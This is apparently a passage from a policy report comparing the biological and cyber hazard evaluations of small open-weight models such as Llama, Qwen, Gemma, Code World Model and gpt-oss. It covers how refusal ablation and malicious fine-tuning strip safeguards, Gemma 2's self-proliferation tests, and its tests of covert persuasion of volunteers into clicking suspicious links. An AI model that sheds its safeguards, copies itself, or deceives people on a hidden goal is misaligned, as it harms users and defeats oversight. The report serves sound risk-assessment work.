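The measure can also give a model that knows nothing a score above zero. A model that guesses every WMDP answer and complies with every request scores 0.25 × 1, or 0.25. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 0.23 after malicious fine-tuning, lower than such a model would. Correcting accuracy for guessing lowers the smallest Llama model's score from 0.33 to 0.25 and the largest model's from 0.68 to 0.64. The largest then scores 2.6 times as high as the smallest, rather than about twice as high.

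Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger if models are worse at the dangerous questions. They probably are, because the dangerous requests are open-ended and a useful answer might need many correct details in the right order. Even on WMDP's biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 72% to 46% when they removed the answer options. At 46% accuracy, the ablated model would score 0.45 instead of 0.73.

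Knowledge and willingness are also interchangeable in the product. A model that knows every answer but refuses three in eight requests scores 0.625, the same as a model that never refuses but knows only half the answers and guesses the rest. The first is more useful to an attacker, who can repeat a refused request but cannot easily tell which of the second model's answers are wrong. This matters especially for small models, because their accuracy is the lower of the two factors once the safeguards are gone.

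The main finding was that the safety gap, the difference between a model's score before and after its safeguards are removed, widens with model size. This holds broadly, though not at every step. In the Qwen family, the gap under refusal ablation grew from 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 72 billion, but well over half of the increase came from the larger model scoring lower as released, because it refused more requests. Among the Llama models, the gap under ablation was wider at 8 billion parameters (0.73) than at 70 billion (0.66), because Llama 3.3 70B already complied with 18% of the requests before ablation.

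A narrow gap is therefore no reassurance about an open-weight model. Qwen2.5 1.5B has one because it was willing to help from the start.

### What the results show about size

Larger models score higher in both families, but in biology the gains shrink quickly. Llama's biology accuracy rose 16 points from 1 to 8 billion parameters, 9 points from 8 to 70 billion, and 3 points from 70 to 405 billion. After correction for guessing, the four models' scores are about 43%, 64%, 76% and 80%. By this measure, the 8-billion-parameter model, which runs on an ordinary laptop, has about four-fifths as much biology knowledge as the 405-billion-parameter model, which needs a server full of graphics cards.

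In cyber, the same steps added 10, 11 and 5 points, so scores kept rising for longer, but from a much lower level. The smallest Llama model scored 36%, which corresponds to knowing about 15% of the answers, and the largest scored 62%, which corresponds to knowing about 49%. Very small models may do badly on the cyber questions because many of these questions require reading code.

Scores depend on the developer as well as on model size. Qwen2.5 7B beat the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B by 7 points in cyber, and Qwen2.5 32B beat Llama 3.3 70B by 4. Qwen2.5 32B also came within a point of Llama 3.1 405B in cyber and within four in biology. A rule that used parameter count alone to decide which models need testing would have put these two models in very different classes despite their similar scores.

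Biology scores flatten partly because the test has little room left to show that a larger model knows more. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives WMDP biology scores between 83% and 86% for three much larger open-weight models: Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. A model that scores 81% is already close to the highest results in either study. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that a 32-billion-parameter model would be as useful as a much larger one to someone planning an attack.

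*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on making models resistant to attacks and to unwanted knowledge, reports that raters examined 128 of the cyber questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. It adds that these questions tend to be more basic. They probably raise small models' scores a little, since small models are most likely to get basic questions right.

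Dombrowski and colleagues point out that two model families from 2024 are a narrow basis for a general rule. The models had ordinary safeguards, such as training on examples of refusals. The researchers did not test models whose developers had tried to make the safeguards resistant to fine-tuning, although they cite later work that found such protections fairly brittle. They also did not try to increase the models' knowledge with further training on biology or hacking texts, so their accuracy figures are not worst-case estimates.

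### Newer models of the same size

Small models have improved a lot on general tests since 2024, and their hazardous knowledge might have grown too. One way to check is to compare the 2024 results with the scores that unlearning papers report for untreated models.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied whether unlearning survives when users compress a model to four bits. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared how twelve unlearning methods change a model internally. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested moving hazardous knowledge into extra experts that a developer could delete before release. The table gives rounded scores for the untreated models, with biology first and cyber second.

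| Model | Dombrowski and colleagues | Sadhu and colleagues | Ataee and Triantafillou | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 66 / 40 | 69 / 40 | 62 / 40 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 73 / 46 | 76 / 48 | 70 / 44 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 75 / 53 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024) | 81 / 61 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | – | 73 / 52 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | – | 80 / 54 | – | – |
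| Qwen3 32B (2025) | – | – | 82 / 60 | – |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (2026) | – | – | – | 83 / 58 |
| Intern-S2 (2026) | – | – | – | 83 / 59 |

Scores for the two Llama models in the first rows vary with who did the testing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70%, 73% and 76% in biology in tests by three teams, and 72% in a test by O'Brien and colleagues. Differences in prompts, question samples and the exact model version may all contribute. Sadhu and colleagues describe a sample of only 100 hazard questions, which would give a margin of error of plus or minus eight or nine points. Gains of a few points between papers therefore mean little without a common baseline.

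Sadhu and colleagues scored both Llama models about 3 points higher in biology than Dombrowski and colleagues did, which gives a rough correction for comparing the two sets of results. Subtracting 3 points from the Qwen3 8B score leaves about 77%, compared with 75% for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen3 4B falls to about 70%, while a straight line between the 2024 Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on a logarithmic scale of size, predicts about 72% for a model of that size. Neither result is clear evidence that the newer generation has more hazardous knowledge of biology.

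A gain is more plausible for Qwen3 32B. Ataee and Triantafillou scored the two Llama models 3 to 4 points lower than Dombrowski and colleagues did, so their 82% for Qwen3 32B might correspond to about 85% on the 2024 scale, against 81% for Qwen2.5 32B. But this adjustment is least reliable for high scorers, because differences in method probably matter less when a model can already answer most of the questions. A score of 85% would also be near the highest of any open-weight model.

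There is no sign of progress in cyber. Qwen3 8B scored about the same as Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen3 32B about the same as Qwen2.5 32B. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scored 3 points lower than Qwen2.5 32B, which dates from 2024. Jin and colleagues tested none of the models that the other teams did, so part of the 3-point gap may come from their method.

The scores of models this size rose more before 2024 and have moved much less since. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 8 to 10 points higher in biology than Li and colleagues had reported for Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 10 points higher in cyber.

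The most likely explanation is that WMDP, especially in biology, mainly tests recall of facts, and a model's size limits how many it can store. Much of the recent improvement in small models has come from training them to reason through problems and use tools, which helps little with questions about obscure facts. If this explanation is right, newer small models could be more capable in ways that matter to an attacker without scoring higher on WMDP.

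Mixture-of-experts models can use the same knowledge with less computation. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, slightly above the usual size limit for a small model, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It scored 83% on WMDP biology, 17 points higher than Llama 3.2 3B, which does roughly as much arithmetic per token. Meta measured the same score for Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits, the weights of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B take up about 18 gigabytes, so someone with a single high-end gaming graphics card can run it and get answers quickly.

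## Google's Gemma models from 2024 to 2026

Outside researchers produced most of the scores compared so far. Google has also tested its own small models, the Gemma family, which it builds from the research behind its larger, closed Gemini models. Google published fewer hazard results with each of the three generations, while the models became much better at science and programming.

### Gemma 2: three hacking suites and one word on weapons knowledge

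Google released Gemma 2 in 2024 in sizes of about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Its report, *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), has the fullest hazard results of the three generations. The evaluators ran the 27-billion-parameter model on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges and compared its results with those of two Gemini models and CodeGemma 7B, a programming version of the first Gemma. The table gives the number of challenges each model solved.

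| Model | InterCode-CTF (76 challenges) | Google's own suite (13) | Suite based on Hack The Box (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 | 4 | 0 |

On InterCode-CTF, the easiest suite, Gemma 2 27B solved nearly three times as many challenges as CodeGemma 7B. It solved six more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of the previous Gemini generation, though a lead that small could be due to chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved far more than either. Google left out the InterCode challenges that need internet access, so these counts aren't comparable with other teams' results.

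On the two harder suites, Gemma 2 27B solved one of 26 challenges. None of the four models solved any challenge in the Hack The Box suite, so those results can't show whether a model came close to solving one or had no chance.

Google's "self-proliferation" tests cover the skills a model would need to set up copies of itself on other machines and obtain the computing power to run them. The tests count partial progress as well as completed tasks. Gemma 2 27B completed none of the ten tasks, not even the easiest, which was installing a Bitcoin wallet. But it completed 22 of the 45 intermediate steps, compared with 16 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

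Google also tested whether the model could spot flaws in code. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, it scored between 53% and 63%, which Google considered close to chance. On a fourth set, SecretPatch, it scored 72%, compared with 74% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 67% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The small model came closest to the large ones in persuasion, which matters for hacking because many attacks begin by deceiving someone. Google gave each model a secret goal in conversations with paid volunteers. Gemma 2 27B persuaded 34% of them to click a suspicious link and 11% to run obscure code in their browsers, compared with 36% and 17% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google suspects that volunteers were too trusting because they were in a study.

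Google tested the Gemma models' knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear hazards with a private set of multiple-choice questions, and their knowledge of chemical hazards with a separate set. It concluded that this knowledge was "low", but gave no score, number of questions, comparison model or expert baseline. It tested the instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to hold a conversation, and described no attempt to remove their refusals or to raise their abilities through further training.

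### Gemma 3: fewer tests

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, in sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025), the company said it had run a "streamlined" set of safety tests because thoroughly testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. It reserved in-depth assessments for models that might pose a heightened risk.

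Google repeated the knowledge questions on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards for Gemma 3 because the models had improved at science and mathematics. It again found their knowledge to be "low" and gave no scores. It published no results for hacking, flaw detection, self-proliferation or persuasion.

The reasoning behind the shorter list is sound if the more capable model was safely below the threshold without its safeguards. Google didn't name that model. If its confidence in a Gemini model depended partly on filters or account checks, that confidence would not carry over to Gemma, which users can run without either.

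Gemma 3's gains were also uneven. Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, up from 55.6% for Gemma 2 27B. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 10.0%, up from 9.2%, while Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 44.3%. This fits the lack of a clear WMDP gain in the newer small Qwen models.

### Gemma 4: a large jump and no hazard results

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. The largest version has 31 billion parameters, which makes it borderline small, while other versions can run on phones. Gemma 4 added a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

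The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The Gemma 4 figures are with thinking mode switched on, which Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 did not have.

| Approximate size | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 24.7% | 19.2% | 43.4% (E2B) |
| 4 to 9 billion | 28.8% (9B) | 30.8% (4B) | 58.6% (E4B) |
| 12 billion | – | 40.9% | 78.8% |
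| 26 to 31 billion | 34.3% (27B) | 42.4% (27B) | 82.3% (26B), 84.3% (31B) |

GPQA questions have four options, so the correction for guessing applies here too. The largest models' corrected scores are 12%, 23% and 79%. Gemma 4 E2B, which has about 5 billion parameters but uses more than half of them only for quick table lookups, scored slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B had a year earlier.

Independent testing supports the result. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 85.7% for Gemma 4 31B and 79.2% for the 26-billion-parameter version, compared with 76.2% for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B also made this jump, scoring 80.6%.

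It is unclear how much of the gain comes from thinking mode, because Google published no GPQA score for Gemma 4 with thinking switched off. This hardly matters for estimating risk, since anyone who downloads the model can switch thinking on.

Gemma 4 31B also scored much higher than Gemma 3 27B on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks (36% versus 4%). The 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 14%, although it nearly matched the 31-billion-parameter version on GPQA. Hacking agents also work through a command line, so the Terminal-Bench gain is a reason to expect better capture-the-flag results from Gemma 4 31B, but Google published none.

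The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) gives no results on biological, chemical or cyber hazards. Its safety results measure how often the models produce content that Google's policies forbid, such as hate speech or instructions for dangerous activities. Google found "minimal" violations at every model size and major improvements over earlier Gemma models.

Google ran these tests without safety filters, but the models still had their refusal training. The results therefore show how the models behave as released and don't measure the knowledge they contain.

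Google DeepMind wrote in its Gemma 4 model card that the models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini, but the card's results section covers only content safety. On its *Gemma 4* product page, the company promises the same "infrastructure security protocols" as for its closed models, but such protocols protect systems and data and do not test what a model can do.

Google may have run hazard tests on Gemma 4 without publishing the results, or it may have decided that the model didn't need them, which its framework allows after an initial screening. The technical report mentions upholding the framework's commitments but doesn't say whether anyone compared Gemma 4 with the framework's thresholds.

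The second explanation would be hard to reconcile with Google's reasoning a year earlier, when it checked Gemma 3's hazardous knowledge because science scores had improved. The largest Gemma 3 model had gained 8 points on GPQA Diamond, and Gemma 4 31B gained another 42.

### Few outside tests

Outside researchers have done little to fill the gap. O'Brien and colleagues' study of WMDP included Gemma 3 4B but not the larger Gemma 3 models.

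Two comparisons from 2026 left out Gemma. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares a new model with twelve open models, none of them a Gemma, on tests that include SecureBio's virology test. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tests 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench. The 22 include open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, but the only Google models are Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which are closed.

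*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) uses 75 prompts to test how robustly two small Gemma models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, refuse biosecurity-related requests. It does not measure how much the models know. Other researchers have tested Gemma 4 on known software flaws, a test of a narrower skill than carrying out an attack.

The Gemma models that matter most for this question have 26 to 31 billion parameters, and the outside evidence on them consists mostly of general benchmarks.

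### What "low" could mean

Google's word could describe a model that scores far below human experts, below a Gemini model, or below the level at which Google would start a deeper investigation. These would be different findings, since a model could score below specialists and still know far more than a novice, or be well behind Gemini while matching every other open model of its size.

WMDP, a public test, allows a rough check. O'Brien and colleagues measured a biology score of 64% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. If Gemma 3's scores rise with size about as much as those of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models did, the 27-billion-parameter version would score about 73%, which is equivalent to knowing a little under two-thirds of the answers and guessing the rest. The much larger open models that Meta tested scored between 83% and 86%. On this test, Gemma 3 27B would probably look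 typical for its size, with a good deal of relevant knowledge. Google's private questions may be harder, or its standard for a rating above "low" may be close to expert level.

Google also described Gemma 2 27B's abilities on complete self-proliferation tasks as "low", and in that case it published the numbers. The model finished none of the tasks but completed nearly half of the intermediate steps, more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra did. A reader who saw only the word "low" would probably have imagined a weaker model.

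Google used "low" for both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, although the largest model's corrected GPQA score nearly doubled between them. Because the word isn't tied to a scale, it can't show whether hazardous knowledge stayed flat, as the SimpleQA scores suggest, or rose within the range Google counts as low.

Google has good reason to keep its questions secret, but publishing the scores would be much less risky. Scores from other models would also help readers interpret "low". Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists the model's results on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions beside those of three other open-weight models, with margins of error.

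Even a published score would leave doubts about practical ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. This matters more for Gemma 4 than for its predecessors because the family's largest gains have been in reasoning. A test of recalled facts might well miss those gains and produce another "low" result. They are more likely to show up in laboratory troubleshooting or a long hacking task, but Google has published neither kind of result for Gemma 4.

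### Google's reasons for releasing the models

Google gave similar reasons for each release. It believes open models spread the benefits of AI, and that it should weigh those benefits against the risk of malicious use. For Gemma 2, it acknowledged the "inherent risk" of an irreversible release but expected a net positive effect. For Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, it promised to share models only when it was confident the benefits significantly outweighed the foreseeable risks.

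Google also reported, with both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, that it had not yet received any reports of malicious use. This is weak evidence, because a developer cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Gemma models more than a billion times by August 2026. That figure includes repeats, but after so many downloads, withdrawing a model could achieve little if a later test found a problem.

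Google's most specific argument was that Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger, powerful open models were already available. Meta made a similar comparison between Code World Model and existing open models. Google's argument has some force, since someone who wants a stronger model can download one or use a copy that another company hosts.

By Google's own figures, though, fewer open models were clearly stronger than Gemma by the time Gemma 3 came out. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, DeepSeek-R1 was the only open model ranked above Gemma 3 27B. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server, whereas Gemma 3 27B fits on one graphics card when compressed to four bits. Private users with ordinary hardware therefore gained more from the release than a comparison with the largest models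 suggests.

The claim of a negligible effect does not appear in the Gemma 4 report, and Google gave no reason for dropping it. Google could still have made the argument, since several open models ranked above Gemma 4 31B in June 2026, but the smallest of them had 744 billion parameters. On December 1, Google released CellGemma. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes it as a version of Gemma 4 E4B that predicts how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes. CellGemma cannot hold a conversation or answer questions, so it provides no evidence about Gemma 4's knowledge of weapons.

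## Meta's assessment of a 32-billion-parameter coding model

Google has published no hazard scores for Gemma 4, but Meta reported detailed results for Code World Model, an open-weight model of about the same size. Meta built it to write code and reason about what code does, and it competes with larger models on software engineering tests. Skill with code can carry over to hacking, so Meta tested the model for cyber risks as well as biological and chemical ones.

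Meta released the model and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* in September 2025. A version of the report dated May 2026 still compares the model with open models from 2025 and applies Meta's 2025 safety framework, which the company had replaced by then. The results therefore assess the model as of its release, before stronger open models appeared in 2026.

### How Meta tested the model

Meta compared Code World Model with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b, which are all larger open-weight models. Even the smallest, gpt-oss-120b, has nearly four times as many parameters as Code World Model. The evaluators used each developer's recommended settings and ran general benchmarks on the three larger models to check that the test set-up had not reduced their performance.

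Some of the biology tests, such as WMDP, are public, while others are private, so models are less likely to have seen their questions in training. Meta wrote two of the private tests with outside specialists, who identified laboratory work that matters for biological threats and based the questions on less harmful organisms with similar properties.

The evaluators ran shorter tests several times so that each model answered at least 625 prompts on every text-only biology test. Repetition reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions the test happens to include.

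The hacking results are pass@10 scores, based on ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge.

### Laboratory troubleshooting

SecureBio wrote the three tests that compare models with human specialists. Meta used the 101 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) that need no images. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions about practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a priority. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions about routine laboratory problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, with margins of error.

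| Test | Human experts | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 22.0 | 23.8 ± 6.2 | 40.7 ± 8.3 | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 25.7 ± 8.0 |
| Human pathogens | 31.0 | 31.2 ± 7.8 | 48.1 ± 8.8 | 39.4 ± 8.6 | 33.2 ± 8.7 |
| Molecular biology | 33.0 | 32.7 ± 5.8 | 47.4 ± 6.2 | 41.8 ± 6.7 | 38.5 ± 6.8 |

Code World Model scored within two points of the experts on all three tests, and gpt-oss-120b scored 15 to 17 points higher than Code World Model. The other two models also scored higher, but most of those gaps could be due to chance.

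The scores look low because the tests give no partial credit. Each question lists several statements, from four to ten on the virology and molecular biology tests, and the model must select every correct one and no others. If every question had six statements and a model judged each one independently, it would need to be right on about 79% of statements to score 24%, and on about 86% to score 41%. Random guessing would score less than 2%. A score of 24% therefore reflects real knowledge, whereas on a four-option test such as WMDP it would be no better than guessing.

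### What the expert baselines mean

For the human pathogen and molecular biology tests, the baseline is the median score of expert biologists who each answered only questions matched to their own specialty. A model that reaches this baseline does about as well across all the test's specialties as a typical expert does in their own, which few individual scientists could do.

The baseline also has some uncertainty, because a limited number of people answered a limited number of questions. Meta's table shows a margin of zero for the experts, which makes the match look more exact than it is.

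Even so, "expert level" here means getting about seven in ten questions wrong or incomplete. An expert can often see that bad advice doesn't fit, or run a quick check, but a novice has no good way to tell which three answers in ten are right. The error rate somewhat overstates this problem because the scoring is all-or-nothing, so an answer that misses one of four useful suggestions counts as wrong but might still help.

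A small trial by Reflection, which developed the 501-billion-parameter open model Beam, shows that models with high test scores can give novices little help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 20 people without a scientific education who had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historic pandemic virus, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3, another large open model. Both models score far above SecureBio's expert baselines (52% and 50.5% on the virology test), yet nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero when a specialist graded their plans.

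This is weak evidence that such models are harmless. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points, so a few people may benefit greatly while most don't benefit at all. Refusals may explain some of the zeros, since Beam refused about 65% of high-risk requests on a separate test. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it could not measure uplift over ordinary sources. It does show that beginners don't reliably write good plans with a model that scores high on troubleshooting.

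### Laboratory protocols and biological knowledge

Other tests covered written laboratory procedures. BioLP-Bench is the open-ended test of finding mistakes in protocols. Meta's BioProtocol Proxy has 400 multiple-choice questions about the order of protocol steps and missing steps. The BioKnowledge Proxy is Meta's private test of laboratory knowledge, on which scores fell when questions had several right answers. Scores are again in percent.

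| Test | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7 ± 2.7 | 25.0 ± 3.1 | 15.9 ± 2.6 | 12.5 ± 2.3 |
| BioProtocol Proxy | 43.6 ± 4.7 | 50.3 ± 4.8 | 46.0 ± 4.8 | 51.0 ± 4.7 |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, one right answer | 69.5 ± 5.5 | 76.5 ± 5.3 | 71.8 ± 6.0 | 71.1 ± 6.2 |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, several right answers | 28.7 ± 7.5 | 42.2 ± 8.8 | 40.7 ± 8.8 | 35.2 ± 8.8 |
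| WMDP biology | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 83.2 ± 2.0 |

Meta concluded that Code World Model "consistently performs at or below the level" of the others. The exception is BioLP-Bench, where it beat Qwen3-Coder by five points, a gap larger than the margins of error, even though Qwen3-Coder has 15 times as many parameters. It still trailed gpt-oss-120b by seven points. BioLP-Bench is the only open-ended test in the table, and Code World Model's training to reason step by step before answering may have helped it there.

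On WMDP biology, the model scored lowest of the four models, but about what one would expect for its size. On ProtocolQA, a public test of finding faults in published protocols, it scored about 53% with its best prompt, and all four models scored below the human experts.

### Hacking

The table shows how many challenges each model solved in ten attempts, along with accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions.

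| Test | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 14 easy challenges | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Cybench, 18 medium | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cybench, 8 hard | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cybench, all 40 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| Hack The Box, 10 machines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Native code exploitation, 12 tasks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| WMDP cyber | 63.6% | 61.4% | 70.5% | 69.0% |

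Code World Model did relatively better at hacking than at biology. It matched Qwen3-Coder on Cybench and was one challenge behind gpt-oss-120b. But with only 40 challenges, a 25% solve rate has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the test could not have detected a moderate difference between the models. Meta gave no margins of error for its hacking challenges.

Hack The Box is a training platform where people practise breaking into virtual machines. Meta's evaluators tested the models on ten of these machines, describing the target, the types of flaw it contained and the intermediate steps. When a model failed a step, they supplied the answer and let it try the next one. Even with this help, no model took over a machine. Code World Model completed 41% of the steps on average, about the same as gpt-oss-120b (42%) and less than Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick (54% each). These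 percentages overstate how far the models would have got alone, because in a real attack a failed step usually blocks the ones after it.

In the native code tasks, which Meta wrote, a model had to exploit a memory flaw in a compiled program and, in most cases, run its own code on a remote system. All the successes came on the five easy tasks. The models lost track of long sequences of steps, guessed when they should have used debugging tools, and could not go beyond well-known techniques.

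All four models scored close to zero on these hard tests, so the results are little help in judging which model is stronger. They are more useful for judging the distance to Meta's threshold. According to Meta (2025), automating the takeover of a well-protected company requires, among other abilities, reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level. Code World Model solved one of eight hard challenges, with ten attempts at each.

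### The limits of the tests

Meta did not include malicious fine-tuning in its assessment. Code World Model refused almost none of the knowledge questions, so removing its refusals would hardly change those scores. Refusals could matter more in the hacking tests, where Meta saw soft refusals. It is unknown how much the model would improve if someone trained it on virology or hacking material. The evaluators acknowledged that a fuller assessment would include malicious fine-tuning and said they planned to do it in future.

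Meta also left malicious fine-tuning out of its later tests of Muse Spark, this time because the model is closed and users cannot access its weights.

The hacking agents had only basic tools, and Meta said that reverse-engineering programs and aids to memory and planning might have revealed more ability. The evaluators chose the 15-minute limit because successful attempts usually ended well before it and extra time added almost nothing. That is a good reason for these models with these tools, but the limit would lower results more for a model that could stay on task longer. By comparison, Reflection allowed Beam two and a half hours for each attempt at its computer-based biology tasks.

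Meta also left out questions with images, did not test attacks on cloud systems and ran no study with human participants. WMDP was its only test of chemistry.

Most of these limits make a model's abilities look smaller than they are. Because they affected all four models, they distort the comparison between them less, provided each model would gain about equally from better tools and further training.

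### Why Meta rated the model "moderate"

Meta's 2025 framework rates a model "moderate" if it would not give significant uplift toward a threat scenario. Meta will not release a model rated "high". The framework ties neither rating to a score. Meta wrote that the science of evaluation could not yet measure uplift definitively, so senior managers decide with advice from experts.

The evaluators reasoned that releasing Code World Model was unlikely to add to the risk of Meta's threat scenarios because it was no more capable than three open models already available. Meta's framework partly supports this reasoning, since it counts an outcome as catastrophic only if nobody could already bring it about with existing tools. But the framework defines the ratings by how much a model helps an attacker, and it uses comparable models mainly to track progress and choose tests.

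Being "no better than gpt-oss-120b" implies "no significant uplift" only if gpt-oss-120b itself gives no significant uplift, or if its help no longer counts because people already have it. Meta's conclusion that the model poses no frontier risks beyond those already present fits the second assumption. That conclusion does not establish how much any of the four models would help.

By contrast, Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* placed that model in the "high" category for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. One reason was its laboratory troubleshooting, which was substantially above the expert baselines, with scores of 49.7% on the virology test, 55.7% on human pathogens and 54.4% on molecular biology. Another was its results on private tests of the obstacles an attacker would face. On the biological part, Muse Spark scored 50.0% and an unnamed open model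 scored 56.3%. If matching an open model were enough for a "moderate" rating, this result would have supported one.

Under Meta's newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model crosses the threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Evaluators still test comparable models, but only for context. Code World Model would probably have been below this threshold too, since it scored only about half to three-fifths as high as Muse Spark on the three SecureBio tests and was far from professional hacking ability. That argument would have been stronger than the one Meta made, because it doesn't depend on what other companies had already released.

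### Judging a model by what is already available

Comparison with existing models is a suitable basis for deciding whether to release a model. If Meta had withheld Code World Model, people could still have downloaded gpt-oss-120b, which did better on every biology test with published scores. Wallace and colleagues also gave this kind of comparison extra weight for OpenAI's open models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the same reasoning but criticises most evaluations for not making the comparison systematically, whereas Meta's did.

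But, as with Gemma 3, a comparison with much larger models does not account for who can run them, and Meta included no other model of around 32 billion parameters. Including one would probably not have changed the conclusion, at least on WMDP, since Qwen2.5 32B had already scored 81% in biology and 61% in cyber, compared with 78% and 64% for Code World Model. It is less clear whether any small model available at the time matched Code World Model's troubleshooting scores.

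Small models also cost less to train further, so more people can modify them. According to the risk management framework, a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm could follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections and better reasoning makes misuse more practical.

A more basic problem is that small models almost always pass the standard. The largest open models are nearly always stronger, so a small model will pass if the comparison includes a few of them. The standard is therefore a poor guide to whether small models are approaching a dangerous level.

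The open-model baseline has also risen. On the human pathogen test, the best open model in Meta's comparison scored 48.1% in September 2025. In April 2026, Meta measured 53.8% for the open model Kimi K2.5. In November, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models that Reflection tested, and Reflection rated its biological risk "Limited", meaning no material increase relative to comparable open models. Each of the two increases is smaller than the margin of nearly nine points that Meta gave for the best score in its table, so each new model could be judged roughly equal to the last, even though the total increase is 13 points. The November figures come from a newer release of the test, so the comparison is approximate.

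Small models' scores have also risen. Reflection's comparison included Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open model that Meta released in October 2026. All 13 models scored at least 48.3%, so Muse Glimmer at least matched the best model in Meta's 2025 comparison and beat Code World Model by at least 17 points. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), explains that the model learned partly from Muse Spark, through a method in which a small model produces text and a larger one guides its corrections. The card rates chemical and biological risks as "moderate or lower".

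## OpenAI's gpt-oss after fine-tuning for harm

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The same day, it published a study in which its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could through malicious fine-tuning. This was central to OpenAI's assessment, but Meta left it out of its assessment of Code World Model a month later.

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues argue that these figures describe only the model as released, which a determined attacker will modify. "Uncensored" versions of open-weight models are already common online. Of the three that Wallace and colleagues cite, two are altered versions of models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

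Testing only the released model understates the worst case because refusals count as failures and the test misses abilities that further training would add. On OpenAI's long-form biology test, gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

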